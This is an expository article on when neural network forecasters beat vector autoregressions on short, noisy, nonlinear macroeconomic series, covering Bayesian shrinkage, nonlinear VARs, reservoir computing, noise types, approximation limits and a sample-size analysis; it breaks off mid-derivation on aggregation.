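# Neural Networks versus Vector Autoregressions for Forecasting Nonlinear Series with High Noise and Short Samples

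## Vector autoregressions, neural forecasters and two kinds of noise

A vector autoregression (VAR) forecasts several related time series together, each as a linear function of recent values of all of them. The economist Christopher Sims brought it into macroeconomics in 1980, and economists still use it to forecast inflation, output and interest rates. A neural forecaster uses a neural network to predict future values from the same past values, through a nonlinear function whose shape comes from the data.

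A neural network can represent linear relationships as well as nonlinear ones, but this flexibility means it needs more data than a linear VAR, and macroeconomic records are short and noisy. When does a network forecast several related series better than a linear VAR under these conditions? Some forecasters expect networks to do better because economies, like the weather, follow nonlinear rules. Others find well-regularised linear models hard to beat on the data that exist. A newer proposal is to train the network on many other series first, so that the length of the series at hand matters less.

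### The linear model

Write $y_t$ for the values of $p$ series in period $t$. A VAR with $L$ lags is

$$y_t = v + A_1 y_{t-1} + A_2 y_{t-2} + \dots + A_L y_{t-L} + \varepsilon_t .$$

Here $v$ is a vector of $p$ intercepts, each $A_l$ is a $p \times p$ matrix of coefficients, $L$ is the lag order, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the part of $y_t$ that the past does not explain, with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, use an example with inflation, output growth and a short-term interest rate. There, one entry of $A_1$ measures how much last month's inflation changes this month's forecast of the interest rate.

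With $p$ series, each lag's coefficient matrix has $p^2$ entries, so $L$ lags contribute $p^2L$ coefficients. Three series with 12 monthly lags give 108, or 37 per equation including the intercept. Twenty series with 12 lags give 4,800. The count rises with the square of $p$ but only linearly with $L$.

Least squares picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared one-step errors. If the rows of a matrix $Y$ are the observations of $y_t$, and each row of a matrix $X$ holds a 1 for the intercept and the matching lagged values, the solution is $\hat\Phi = (X'X)^{-1}X'Y$, where $\hat\Phi$ collects all the coefficients. The formula needs at least as many periods as there are coefficients in one equation. The estimates become erratic well before the sample shrinks to that limit, because least squares fits chance patterns in the sample along with real ones.

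A longer lag order always fits the estimation sample at least as well as a shorter one, so fit alone cannot settle $L$. Information criteria deal with this by adding a charge for every coefficient. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) selects the $L$ that minimises

$$\ln|\hat\Sigma_L| + \frac{\ln T}{T}\,p^2L ,$$

where $T$ is the number of periods and $|\hat\Sigma_L|$, the determinant of the estimated error covariance, measures how badly the model fits. With three series and 269 quarters, one more lag adds nine coefficients and a charge of about 0.19. BIC therefore keeps the extra lag only if it cuts the determinant by some 17 per cent. The Akaike criterion replaces $\ln T$ with 2 and demands a cut of only 6 or 7 per cent, so it tends to choose longer lags.

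A forecaster can keep all the lags instead of dropping some, and apply shrinkage, which pulls the estimated coefficients towards zero or another simple value to reduce estimation error. A Bayesian VAR does this with a prior, a probability distribution for the coefficients that the forecaster fixes before looking at the data. The usual choice is the Minnesota prior, which *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) traces to Doan and colleagues (1984) and Litterman (1986). According to *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs* (2022), Litterman's version assumes that a variable's own past explains most of its movement and that recent lags matter more than distant ones.

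In numbers, the prior gives each variable's own first lag a mean of 1, or of 0 if the series is already in growth rates or other changes, and gives every other lag coefficient a mean of 0. With a mean of 1, the starting point for each equation is a random walk with drift, as *Bayesian inference, on-line forecasting and model choice for large VAR models* (2026) spells out. The prior variance of the coefficient on lag $l$ of variable $j$ in the equation for variable $i$ is

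$$\frac{\lambda^2}{l^2}\,\theta_{ij}\,\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_j^2},$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is 1 for a variable's own lags and smaller for the lags of other variables, and the ratio of error variances corrects for units of measurement. Take $\lambda = 0.2$ as an illustration. The own first lag then has a prior standard deviation of 0.2, the fourth lag 0.05 and the twelfth less than 0.02, so the data must speak very clearly before a twelfth lag gets any weight.

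Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models*, use a form of this prior that keeps the estimate in a single formula:

$$\bar\Phi = (X'X + \Omega_0^{-1})^{-1}(X'Y + \Omega_0^{-1}\Phi_0),$$

with $\Phi_0$ for the prior means and $\Omega_0$ for the prior variances. The result is a weighted compromise between prior and data. As $\lambda$ goes to zero the data stop mattering, and as $\lambda$ grows the estimate approaches least squares. The extra term also keeps the inverse in existence when an equation has more coefficients than there are periods. One price of the convenient formula is that $\theta_{ij}$ must equal 1 throughout, so the forecaster cannot shrink the lags of other variables harder than own lags. Carriero and colleagues also tried a version without this restriction and found broadly similar results.

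### From the VAR to the network

Stack the lagged values into one long vector $x_t = (y_{t-1}, \dots, y_{t-L})$ with $pL$ entries. The VAR becomes $y_t = v + A x_t + \varepsilon_t$, where $A$ places the $L$ lag matrices side by side. A neural autoregression with one hidden layer of $k$ units is

$$y_t = c + C\,\phi(Bx_t + b) + \varepsilon_t .$$

The matrix $B$ forms $k$ weighted sums of the lagged values. The activation function $\phi$, often the S-shaped hyperbolic tangent (tanh), bends each sum, and $C$ combines the bent sums into $p$ forecasts. Now let $\phi$ be linear, $\phi(z) = z$. Then

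$$y_t = (c + Cb) + CB\,x_t + \varepsilon_t ,$$

which is a VAR with intercept $c + Cb$ and lag matrices $CB$. With $k$ at least as large as $p$, the product $CB$ can equal any set of VAR coefficients. With fewer hidden units it gives a restricted VAR, in which all the forecasts depend on only $k$ combinations of the past. Everything the network adds to a VAR therefore comes from the bend in $\phi$.

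That bend requires more parameters. With three series, 12 lags and ten hidden units, the network has 403, against 111 for the VAR. There is also no closed formula for the network's best fit, so training starts from random weights and changes them step by step to lower the squared error. Different starting weights can lead to different forecasts, so Carriero and colleagues average over several networks. Their neural model forecasts each series from 12 of its own lags only, and its training includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is also a form of shrinkage. Because tanh is almost a straight line near zero, a network with small weights in $B$ behaves much like a VAR.

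Between the two stands the nonlinear VAR (NVAR), which keeps the linear terms and adds nonlinear functions $h$ of the lagged values:

$$y_t = c + A x_t + D\,h(x_t) + \varepsilon_t .$$

The model reduces to the VAR when $D$ is zero, and to the neural autoregression when $A$ is zero and $h$ is a hidden layer. *'Next Generation' Reservoir Computing* (2022) attributes the name to the construction's close resemblance to a classical VAR with products of the inputs as additional features.

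Gauthier, Bollt and colleagues (2021), in *Next Generation Reservoir Computing*, fix $h$ in advance as all the squares and pairwise products of the lagged values. They arrived at this form from reservoir computing, which feeds the data through a large random network and trains only the output weights. Because $h$ is fixed, the model is linear in its coefficients, and they estimate it by ridge regression, which is the Bayesian formula above with prior means of zero and one common prior variance. For a simulated weather system with three variables and two time points as input, the model has 28 features: a constant, 6 linear terms and 21 squares and products. The number grows quickly, and three series with 12 lags already need 703 features per equation. *Uncertainty Quantification of Next Generation Reservoir Computing* (2026) also points out this problem, along with the strong dependence among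 features that all derive from the same lagged values.

The alternative is to learn $h$. *Adaptive Nonlinear Vector Autoregression* (Azimov, López-Moreno and colleagues, 2025) replaces the products with a small tanh network and trains it jointly with the linear part. If the learned features are useless, their output weights can fall towards zero, which leaves a linear forecaster. The models in both papers also forecast the change from one period to the next instead of the level. With all weights at zero, such a model forecasts no change, so a penalty on the weights pulls it towards a random walk, much as the Minnesota prior does.

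### Process noise and observation noise

The word "noise" covers two things that affect forecasts differently. Let $s_t$ be the true state of a system, $F$ the rule that moves it forward, and $y_t$ the recorded value. Process noise consists of random shocks $\eta_t$ that enter the system and change its later course:

$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t) + \eta_{t+1}$$
$$y_t = s_t$$

Observation noise is measurement error $e_t$ in the record, which leaves the system itself untouched:

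$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t)$$
$$y_t = s_t + e_t$$

Suppose a system follows $F(s) = 4s(1-s)$, starting from 0.30. Without noise, the next two values are 0.84 and about 0.54. If process noise adds 0.01 to the first of these, the system moves to 0.85 and the following value becomes 0.51. If observation noise adds 0.01, the recorded value is also 0.85, but the next true value is still about 0.54. In an economy, a strike that cuts production is process noise, because later output starts from the lower level. Sampling error in a survey of employers is observation noise. Macroeconomic series contain both, which is the general case in the framework that McGoff, Mukherjee and Pillai (2012) present in *Statistical Inference for Dynamical Systems*. They also cite a result by Ornstein and Weiss that, in a certain abstract sense, the two kinds cannot in general be distinguished from data.

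Process noise makes estimation less difficult than observation noise does. With process noise alone, the inputs are exact and only the target is uncertain, as least squares assumes. Observation noise corrupts the inputs as well. Suppose a series follows $s_{t+1} = a s_t + \eta_{t+1}$, and the recorded series $y_t$ includes measurement error with a standard deviation 30 per cent as large as that of $s_t$. A regression of $y_{t+1}$ on $y_t$ then gives a slope near $0.92a$, however long the sample, because the error in $y_t$ biases the estimate toward zero. Extra lags help because several noisy readings locate the current state better than one. A forecaster may therefore need many lags even when the true state depends only on the previous period.

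The noise floor is the error that remains even for a forecaster who knows $F$ exactly. Under process noise, the one-step floor is the standard deviation of the shock. The floor rises with the horizon as more shocks arrive. With $a = 0.9$ and no measurement error, the floor 12 steps ahead is 2.2 times the one-step floor. Under observation noise, a forecaster who knows the rule must still estimate the present state from imperfect readings. This matters in chaotic systems, which are deterministic systems where small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. In *Denoising Deterministic Time Series*, Lalley and Nobel (2002) prove that averaging similar stretches of a record can recover the true states of certain chaotic systems if the errors stay within a small bound. They also show that when the errors are Gaussian, and therefore unbounded, for many smooth systems no procedure can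 recover the states, however long the record.

Carriero, Huber and Pettenuzzo (2026), in *Double Descent and Benign Overfitting in Macroeconomic Forecasting*, split the expected squared forecast error of a linear model into squared bias, variance and an irreducible term $\sigma^2$. The choice between a VAR and a network can change the bias and the variance but not $\sigma^2$.

### Making and scoring forecasts

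A one-step forecast puts the latest $L$ observations into the fitted equation and sets the unknown error to zero. Two steps ahead, one of the inputs does not exist yet. An iterated forecast fills the gap with the model's own previous forecast:

$$\hat y_{T+2} = v + A_1 \hat y_{T+1} + A_2 y_T + \dots + A_L y_{T+2-L} ,$$

and carries on in the same way to longer horizons, so any error in an early step feeds into the later ones. The direct method avoids the feedback by fitting a separate equation for each horizon.

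A nonlinear model such as a neural network can also miss the mean when it iterates its point forecasts, even if it has learned the rule perfectly. Suppose the next value is equally likely to be 0 or 2, and the value after that is its square. The average forecast for the next value is 1, and squaring that gives 1, but the average of the squared outcomes, 0 and 4, is 2. Simulating many random paths and averaging them removes the discrepancy. In a VAR with known coefficients, iterating point forecasts gives the right mean without simulation.

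The standard score is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared forecast error. Since RMSE depends on the units of the series, studies usually report a relative RMSE, the model's RMSE divided by that of a simple benchmark. A ratio below one means the model is more accurate than the benchmark. The benchmark varies between studies. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar divide by the error of an autoregression with one lag, while Chen and Wang divide by the error of persistence, a forecast that repeats the latest observation, so their ratios are not comparable.

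The noise floor also limits how low the ratio can go. If the benchmark has a mean squared error of 1.10 and noise accounts for 1.00 of it, a forecaster who knew the true system would still have a root mean squared error 0.95 times the benchmark's. On a very noisy series, a 5 per cent gain may be the largest possible, whereas on a clean simulated series a good model can cut the error to a small fraction of the benchmark's.

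A fair test keeps the data in chronological order. The forecaster estimates coefficients on a training period, uses a later validation period to choose settings such as the lag order or the number of hidden units, and scores the final model on an even later test period. Shuffling the dates would let a model train on March and May and then forecast April. This is called leakage, which means using information in training or model selection that a forecaster would not have had at the time. Chen and Wang first estimate their models on monthly US data up to December 2014, choose settings with forecasts made from then until December 2018, and test on outcomes from 2020 to 2024, refitting every December. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar start with data to the end of 1984 and re-estimate their econometric models as each month's data arrive.

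Even when data are split in date order, later information can leak into a forecast test because statistical agencies revise their figures. Today's number for output in 1990 is not the one a forecaster had in 1990. The St. Louis Fed's *FRED-MD and FRED-QD* page offers past vintages of its monthly database, which show the data as published at a given date, back to August 1999. Chen and Wang use revised data and say that their exercise does not reconstruct what forecasters knew at the time.

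### How much data there is

FRED-MD is a public database of monthly US series that researchers widely use to compare forecasts. Its April 2026 file has 126 series and spans 807 months, from January 1959 to March 2026, according to *FRED-MD*, a documentation page for the forecasting software package macroforecast. The quarterly counterpart has 245 series but spans only 269 quarters, according to macroforecast's *FRED-QD* page. Some series are shorter. New orders for consumer goods begin in 1992 and provide 409 months of data, and quarterly manufacturing output begins in 1987 and provides 156 quarters.

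Against these lengths stand the following parameter counts.

| Model | Inputs | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| VAR | 3 series, 4 quarterly lags | 39 |
| VAR | 3 series, 12 monthly lags | 111 |
| Neural autoregression, 10 hidden units | 3 series, 12 monthly lags | 403 |
| NVAR with all squares and products | 3 series, 12 monthly lags | 2,109 |
| Transformer network of Chen and Wang | 3 series, 24 monthly lags | 2,908 |
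| VAR | 126 series, 6 monthly lags | 95,382 |

The last row has 757 coefficients in each equation for about 800 usable months. A seventh lag would make ordinary least squares impossible, as two lags of all 245 series already do in the quarterly database. VARs of that size are usable only with shrinkage or some other restriction. The transformer, a network that computes a new set of weights on past dates for each input window, has more parameters than its first training period had recorded values (three series over 660 months). A raw parameter count somewhat overstates the estimation burden, since weight decay and early stopping restrict a network much as a prior restricts a VAR. Pretrained forecasters are far larger, with up to about 311 million parameters among the models that Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar describe, but almost all the information used to estimate those parameters comes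 from other series.

The record may also contain less information about nonlinear behaviour than its length suggests. If an economy departs from linear behaviour mainly in recessions, only a few periods are informative. The National Bureau of Economic Research dates nine US recessions between 1960 and 2024. Chen and Wang therefore advise anyone fitting a nonlinear model to check that each relevant state of the economy has enough observations.

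Simulated systems have no such limits. Azimov and colleagues generate 5,000 points for a three-variable system and 500,000 for a hundred-variable one. At one point a month, those records would cover about four centuries and more than forty thousand years, respectively. Nonlinear models do not always need that much data. Gauthier and colleagues train their 28-feature NVAR on only 400 points, about as many as the monthly consumer-goods series provides, but those points come directly from the system's equations, with no noise of either kind.

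## The case for neural forecasters on nonlinear systems

Some series follow an exact rule, yet no linear model can forecast them better than a constant forecast does. The logistic map, $F(s) = 4s(1-s)$, used above to distinguish process noise from observation noise, produces such a series. Starting from 0.30, it gives 0.84, 0.54, 0.99, 0.02, 0.09, 0.32, 0.87, with no visible pattern.

Its long-run averages follow from writing $s_t = \sin^2\theta$. Since $4\sin^2\theta\cos^2\theta = \sin^2 2\theta$, each step doubles the angle, and for almost every starting value the angles spread evenly around the circle in the long run. Two successive values are then

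$$s_t = \tfrac12 - \tfrac12\cos 2\theta, \qquad s_{t+1} = \tfrac12 - \tfrac12\cos 4\theta .$$

A cosine averages zero over the circle and its square averages one half, so the series has mean 1/2 and variance 1/8. The covariance of successive values is a quarter of the average of $\cos 2\theta\cos 4\theta$. That product is half the sum of $\cos 2\theta$ and $\cos 6\theta$, which both average zero, so the covariance is zero.

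The slope of the best linear forecast is the covariance divided by the variance, so it is also zero. The forecast is therefore 1/2 in every period, with an RMSE of $\sqrt{1/8}$, or about 0.354, while the true map makes no error. A longer sample does not help, and neither do more lags, because the covariance is zero at every lag. The graph of the map is a symmetrical arch that rises until 1/2 and then falls, so the two halves cancel in a linear fit. With a squared term added, the regression can recover the rule exactly from three transitions.

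Even here, the neural network's advantage is limited to short horizons. The logistic map is chaotic, and a small error doubles at each step on average, so a model accurate to 0.0001 stops tracking the series after about a dozen steps. From then on, its forecasts resemble a different run of the same system, with an RMSE of 0.5, and a constant forecast of 1/2 is more accurate.

### Universal approximation

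Adding the right term is easy when the forecaster knows the rule. The argument for neural networks is that they can represent the rule when the forecaster does not. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks Are Universal Approximators*, proved that a network with a single hidden layer of S-shaped activation functions can approximate practically any function to any accuracy, provided it has enough hidden units. Hornik (1991) gave a version for continuous functions. Choose a continuous target $F$, a closed and bounded set $K$ of inputs, and a tolerance $\epsilon > 0$. If the activation $\phi$ is continuous, bounded and not constant, there are a number of hidden units and a set of weights for which

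$$|F(x) - c - C\phi(Bx + b)| < \epsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } K .$$

A rectified linear unit (ReLU), for example, has the activation $\max(0, z)$, which is flat and then rises in a straight line. This function is unbounded, but later versions of the theorem cover it. A network with $n$ such units can approximate the arch of the logistic map with $n$ connected line segments of equal width, which meet the arch at their endpoints. The largest error is $1/n^2$, or 0.01 with ten units and 0.0001 with a hundred.

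The theorem does not specify how many hidden units a particular problem needs or how to find the weights. It also guarantees nothing outside $K$, so a network that fits the postwar record closely may still behave arbitrarily when inputs leave their historical range, as many inputs did in 2020. Polynomials of high enough degree can also approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set, but networks can often reach a given accuracy with fewer parameters than classical methods need.

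Even when a small network can approximate a function well, finding that network from data can require very many samples. Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021) proved this for the worst case in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*. They considered all functions of $d$ inputs that networks with $n$ nonzero weights approximate to within $n^{-\alpha}$, so a large $\alpha$ means that small networks are very accurate. A learning method may sample the function without noise at $m$ points of its choice, and must then guarantee a maximum error for every function in the class. For networks with at least two hidden layers, they proved that this guaranteed error cannot shrink faster than $m^{-1/d}$, however large $\alpha$ is, and weight decay does not remove this limit. Guaranteeing an error of $\epsilon$ therefore requires on the order of $\epsilon^{-d}$ samples. For an error of 0.1, that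 is on the order of 1,000 samples with three inputs, and $10^{36}$ with the 36 inputs that three series with 12 lags each would provide.

The limit on average error is much milder than the limit on the largest possible error, and forecasters care more about average error. In *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025) showed that the guaranteed root mean squared error can shrink no faster than roughly $m^{-(1/2 + 1/d)}$, where $m$ is the number of samples and $d$ the number of inputs. With 36 inputs, halving the error takes at least 3.7 times as many samples. Grohs and Voigtlaender also proved that methods that come close to $m^{-1/2}$ exist in principle for any number of inputs, although they may be impossible to run in reasonable time.

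These limits concern the hardest functions in a very large class, and a particular economy may follow a much easier one. For example, the logistic map is in the class, and three transitions are enough to identify it if the forecaster knows that the rule is quadratic. The theorems do rule out the argument that a network will forecast well because it can represent anything. The case for networks also needs a reason to think the actual rule is simple or smooth enough to learn from the available sample. *Recurrent Neural Networks for Nonlinear Time Series* makes that condition explicit for recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one period to the next. For data from a broad family of nonlinear VARs, the paper bounds the forecast error by the sum of an estimation error and an approximation error that depends on how smooth the true function is.

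### Reservoir computing and its link to the VAR

Reservoir computing is the best evidence that some nonlinear rules are easy to learn. A reservoir computer is a recurrent network with fixed random internal weights and a trained linear output. If the vector $r_t$ holds the values of its internal nodes,

$$r_t = \phi(W r_{t-1} + U y_{t-1}), \qquad \hat y_t = V r_t .$$

The matrices $U$ and $W$ are random and fixed. Ridge regression computes $V$ in one step, which avoids the slow search for weights that an ordinary network requires.

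It is surprising that so arbitrary a network can forecast at all. To find out why it does, Bollt (2020), in *On Explaining the Surprising Success of Reservoir Computing Forecaster of Chaos?*, removed the bend by setting $\phi(z) = z$. Substituting the first equation into itself repeatedly then gives

$$\hat y_t = VU\,y_{t-1} + VWU\,y_{t-2} + VW^2U\,y_{t-3} + \dots ,$$

which is a VAR with lag matrices $A_l = VW^{l-1}U$. Only $V$ is free, so a reservoir with fewer nodes than there are lagged values is a restricted VAR. If all the eigenvalues of $W$ are smaller than one in absolute value, the lag matrices fade towards zero as $l$ grows. The random weights thus play down distant lags, somewhat as the Minnesota prior does.

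Many reservoir computers also feed the squares of the node values into the output. In a linear reservoir, each node is a weighted sum of past observations, so its square is a weighted sum of their squares and pairwise products. Bollt showed that a linear reservoir with these squared values in its output is a quadratic NVAR. The proof does not extend to the usual tanh reservoir, though that also comes close to a VAR when the inputs are small.

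Bollt compared three reservoir computers, each with 1,000 nodes, on the Lorenz system, a three-variable simulated weather model that the NVAR studies also use. The linear reservoir, equivalent to a VAR, forecast well for a short time and then settled towards zero. The tanh reservoir with squared outputs forecast well for longer, and its trajectories kept the system's characteristic shape even after they left the true path. The linear reservoir with squared outputs did about as well as the tanh version. On the Mackey–Glass equation, another standard chaotic test, a tanh reservoir beat the linear one by a wide margin after training on 10,000 points. Bollt judged these forecasts from plots of individual runs, so the comparison gives a clear ranking on two systems but no error ratios.

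The Lorenz result is stronger evidence for nonlinear terms than for neural networks, since a handful of squares and products did the same job as a thousand nonlinear nodes. Gauthier and colleagues went further and dropped the reservoir. Their 28-feature NVAR, trained on 400 noise-free points, forecast the Lorenz system well for about five Lyapunov times, or about 220 steps. (A small error grows by a factor of about 2.7 in one Lyapunov time.) They obtained similar accuracy, also from 400 points, on an electronic circuit whose equations contain a hyperbolic sine. No polynomial matches that function exactly, so the method can forecast well even when its features don't include the system's true terms. An ordinary reservoir, by contrast, can need 1,000 to 100,000 observations before the effect of its arbitrary starting state fades, and even the lower figure exceeds the 807 months in FRED-MD.

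The linear reservoir's good short forecasts need explaining too, because a VAR has no way to represent the Lorenz rule. Gross (2026), in *Flow map learning in nonlinear vector autoregressive models*, traces them to the sampling interval. When a system moves smoothly and the observations are close together, a linear model can extrapolate the recent curve. With three lags, for example,

$$\hat y_t = 3y_{t-1} - 3y_{t-2} + y_{t-3}$$

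continues the parabola through the last three points, and halving the interval between observations cuts its error by a factor of about eight. Gross found that extra lags lower the one-step error in this way but improve long forecasts only if the model also has enough nonlinear terms. A linear model that does well one step ahead on finely sampled data has therefore not necessarily learned the system. The logistic map jumps about from one period to the next and leaves it nothing to extrapolate.

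Forecasters can fit a VAR to nonlinear series because of a theorem by Herman Wold. The theorem is that a stationary series is a weighted sum of present and past linear forecast errors, which are uncorrelated with one another, plus any part that past values predict exactly by a linear formula. Under a further condition, a VAR with enough lags reproduces this sum. But uncorrelated errors may still be predictable. For the logistic map, the error is the whole deviation from 1/2, and a squared term predicts it perfectly. Bollt notes more generally that a system can have a linear representation even when a nonlinear one describes it better.

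### A test on twenty simulated processes

Chaotic benchmarks favour nonlinear models by construction. In *Forecast accuracy of the linear and nonlinear autoregressive models in macroeconomic modeling*, Taiebnia and Mohammadi (2023) tested models more broadly, on 20 simulated multivariate processes, some linear and some nonlinear. They used general approximators (neural networks, Volterra series and the closely related Wiener series), whereas most nonlinear VARs in economics assume a particular form of nonlinearity, such as a smooth transition between two linear models. A Volterra series sums products of lagged values of increasing degree, so the quadratic NVAR is a Volterra series truncated at the second degree.

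The nonlinear models forecast more accurately, especially networks that predict all the series jointly. This held for both RMSE and the model confidence set, a procedure that discards models until the rest are statistically indistinguishable from the best. Taiebnia and Mohammadi then fitted a small macroeconomic model. In that model, the general approximators could improve on linear and other nonlinear error correction models, which are VARs with an added pull towards a long-run relationship between the series. Nonlinear versions of typical exchange rate and monetary policy models also forecast better than linear ones.

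This study is the most direct support so far for neural forecasters in an economic setting, and including linear processes makes it a fairer test than one on chaos alone. It is hard to judge how far the result carries over to a short monthly record, because only the abstract is available, and it gives the ranking without sample lengths, noise levels or error ratios. A network that wins with 5,000 clean observations might lose with 300 noisy ones. An overall ranking across 20 processes also depends on how many of them are strongly nonlinear.

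### Why an economy might be nonlinear

A linear VAR makes strong assumptions about how an economy responds to shocks. If a shock $\delta$ hits today, the forecast $h$ periods ahead changes by $\Psi_h\delta$, where the matrix $\Psi_h$ depends only on the VAR's coefficients. Doubling the shock therefore doubles the effect, reversing the shock's sign reverses the effect's sign, and the effect is the same in a boom as in a slump.

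Interest rates break this pattern when they reach their floor. Under the Taylor rule, a common description of monetary policy, a central bank with inflation at its 2 per cent target sets its rate at 4 per cent and takes off half a point for every percentage point by which output falls short of potential. Because cash pays zero interest, the rate cannot go far below zero, so the rule becomes

$$i_t = \max(0,\; 4 - 0.5\,g_t),$$

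where $g_t$ is the shortfall. If the shortfall grows from 2 to 4 per cent, the rate drops by a full point. If it grows from 8 to 10 per cent, nothing happens, and the economy loses the help that lower rates would have given. A linear VAR has one coefficient for both cases and can forecast a rate of minus 1 per cent. A network with a single ReLU unit reproduces the floor exactly. The Federal Reserve kept its target range at 0 to 0.25 per cent from December 2008 to December 2015 and again from March 2020 to March 2022, so this behaviour fills about nine years of the US record but comes from only two episodes.

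Recessions suggest a second kind of nonlinearity. US unemployment rose from 5 to 10 per cent between December 2007 and October 2009, then took six years to fall back to 5 per cent. One explanation is that firms can dismiss workers quickly but need time to find and train new ones. In a linear model with symmetric shocks, unemployment would rise and fall at the same average speed.

Financial stress can change the response to a shock as well. A bank with ample capital absorbs a loss and continues to lend. A bank close to its regulatory minimum may have to cut lending and sell assets, which lowers prices and weakens other banks. The same loss then does far more damage. Economists often describe such behaviour with a threshold VAR,

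$$y_t = \begin{cases} v^{(1)} + A^{(1)}x_t + \varepsilon_t & \text{if } z_{t-1} \le \tau \\ v^{(2)} + A^{(2)}x_t + \varepsilon_t & \text{if } z_{t-1} > \tau , \end{cases}$$

where $z$ might be an index of financial stress and $\tau$ is the level at which behaviour changes. This doubles the number of coefficients, and the economist must choose $z$ in advance. A network can learn both the variable and the threshold, if the sample contains enough crises to reveal them.

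These mechanisms make a linear economy implausible, but modelling them could still improve an average score only slightly. Suppose recessions fill one month in eight, squared errors are four times as large in those months, and a nonlinear model cuts them by 20 per cent without changing the rest. Its RMSE over the whole sample is then 0.96 times that of the linear model, before counting any error from estimating the extra parameters. Kauppi and Virtanen (2021), in *Boosting nonlinear predictability of macroeconomic time series*, describe a long debate in which economists often argue that macroeconomic series are inherently nonlinear, yet linear models have mostly produced the better forecasts.

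## The case for linear models with short, noisy data

A linear model can be wrong about how an economy works and still forecast it better than a model of the right form, because the forecaster has to estimate both from the same short record. Chance patterns in that record distort a larger model's coefficients more, and those errors carry into every forecast. *To Explain or to Predict?* (2011) points out that leaving real effects out of a model can improve its forecasts when the data are very noisy, the sample is small or the omitted effects are weak.

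### Noise, approximation error and estimation error

Let $g(x)$ be the best possible forecast of $y$ from inputs $x$. Let $m(x)$ be the best forecast that a particular model could make with unlimited data, and $\hat m(x)$ the forecast it makes after estimation on $n$ observations. The expected squared error on a new observation is

$$E(y-\hat m)^2 = \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{E(g-m)^2}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{E(m-\hat m)^2}_{\text{estimation error}} .$$

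There are no cross terms for models that are linear in their coefficients, because the best fit leaves an error uncorrelated with every regressor. A VAR's approximation error is the part of the true rule that no linear function can capture, which on the logistic map was the whole rule. A large network has almost no approximation error, but its estimation error may be large.

For least squares the estimation error has a simple formula. Suppose a model has $k$ regressors with covariance matrix $\Gamma$, and the sample consists of $n$ independent rows. Noise makes the estimated coefficients miss their targets with covariance $\sigma^2(X'X)^{-1}$, which adds $\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Gamma\,E[(X'X)^{-1}])$ to the squared error of a forecast from new inputs. If the regressors are Gaussian with mean zero, $E[(X'X)^{-1}]$ equals $\Gamma^{-1}/(n-k-1)$. The two matrices cancel, so correlation among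 the regressors makes no difference, and a model of the right form has an expected squared error of

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{k}{n-k-1}\right).$$

Carriero and colleagues use this result in their May 2026 study of double descent, a phenomenon described below. The result gives a larger error than the textbook figure of $\sigma^2 k/n$, which applies when the new observations have the same inputs as the old ones. With 60 regressors and 120 observations, estimation adds error equal to 50 per cent of the noise variance on the old inputs and 102 per cent on new ones. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, prove that the average error of least squares is never smaller on new inputs than on old ones, whatever the distribution of the inputs.

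The formula is only approximate for time series. In a VAR, this month's value is next month's regressor, so a shock also changes later inputs. Macroeconomic data also contain outliers that would be almost impossible under a Gaussian distribution.

### When a flexible model starts to win

Compare a linear model of 8 coefficients with a flexible model of 60 effective parameters. The effective number is the count of freely estimated coefficients that would follow the noise in the sample as closely as the model does. Assume that the flexible model can represent the true rule, while the linear one misses a nonlinear part whose variance is a fraction $a$ of the noise variance. The flexible model has the lower expected error when

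$$\frac{60}{n-61} - \frac{8}{n-9} < a .$$

| Variance of the nonlinear part, relative to noise | Observations needed | Years of monthly data |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 170 | 14 |
| 25% | 275 | 23 |
| 10% | 590 | 49 |
| 5% | 1,110 | 92 |
| 1% | 5,270 | 439 |

These figures are slightly biased towards the linear model, because the nonlinear part it misses also makes its coefficient estimates less accurate. If that part acts like extra noise, the thresholds in the 10 and 50 per cent rows fall to about 580 and 165.

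The flexible model needs a larger sample when the noise is greater. If the nonlinear part has a variance of 0.5, the model needs about 170 observations when the noise variance is 1 and 590 when it is 5. In large samples the requirement is close to $52/a + 70$, where $a$ is the variance of the nonlinear part divided by the noise variance (0.5 and 0.1 in these two cases), so it rises almost in proportion to the noise variance.

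With the 807 months of FRED-MD, the flexible model forecasts better than the linear one only if the variance of the nonlinear part is at least 7 per cent of the noise variance. This threshold rises to 26 per cent with the 269 quarters of the quarterly database, and to 94 per cent with a ten-year window of monthly data. Even above the threshold, the gain may be small. If the nonlinear part's variance is 10 per cent of the noise variance and the forecaster has 800 months of data, the flexible model's RMSE is only 1.3 per cent lower.

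The result depends heavily on the figure of 60 effective parameters. A model that captured the same nonlinearity with 20 effective parameters would need about 150 observations instead of 590. Shrinkage can reduce the number of effective parameters, but it also helps linear models, as in a Bayesian VAR.

### Why adding up can make an economy look linear

Macroeconomic series are totals over millions of people and firms, and over a month or quarter. Aggregation can remove nonlinearity even when every individual behaves nonlinearly. Suppose each of 1,000 firms hires one extra worker as soon as demand passes a certain level, and these levels are spread evenly between 90 and 110. Each firm's hiring jumps at a single point, but as demand rises from 90 to 110, every one-point increase leads 50 more firms to hire, so total employment rises linearly with demand.

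Independent shocks have a similar effect. Granger and Lee (1999), in *The effect of aggregation on nonlinearity*, consider households whose spending $y_{jt}$ follows

$$y_{jt} = \alpha\, y_{j,t-2}\,\varepsilon_{j,t-1} + \varepsilon_{jt}, \qquad \varepsilon_{jt} = e_t + u_{jt} .$$

The effect of last month's shock depends on how much the household was spending a month before that. Each shock has a part $e_t$ common to all households and a part $u_{jt}$ that is specific to one. Total spending $S_t$ by $N$ households is then

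$$S_t = \alpha\, e_{t-1}S_{t-2} + N e_t + \sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(\alpha\, y_{j,t-2}\,u_{j,t-1} + u_{jt}\right).$$

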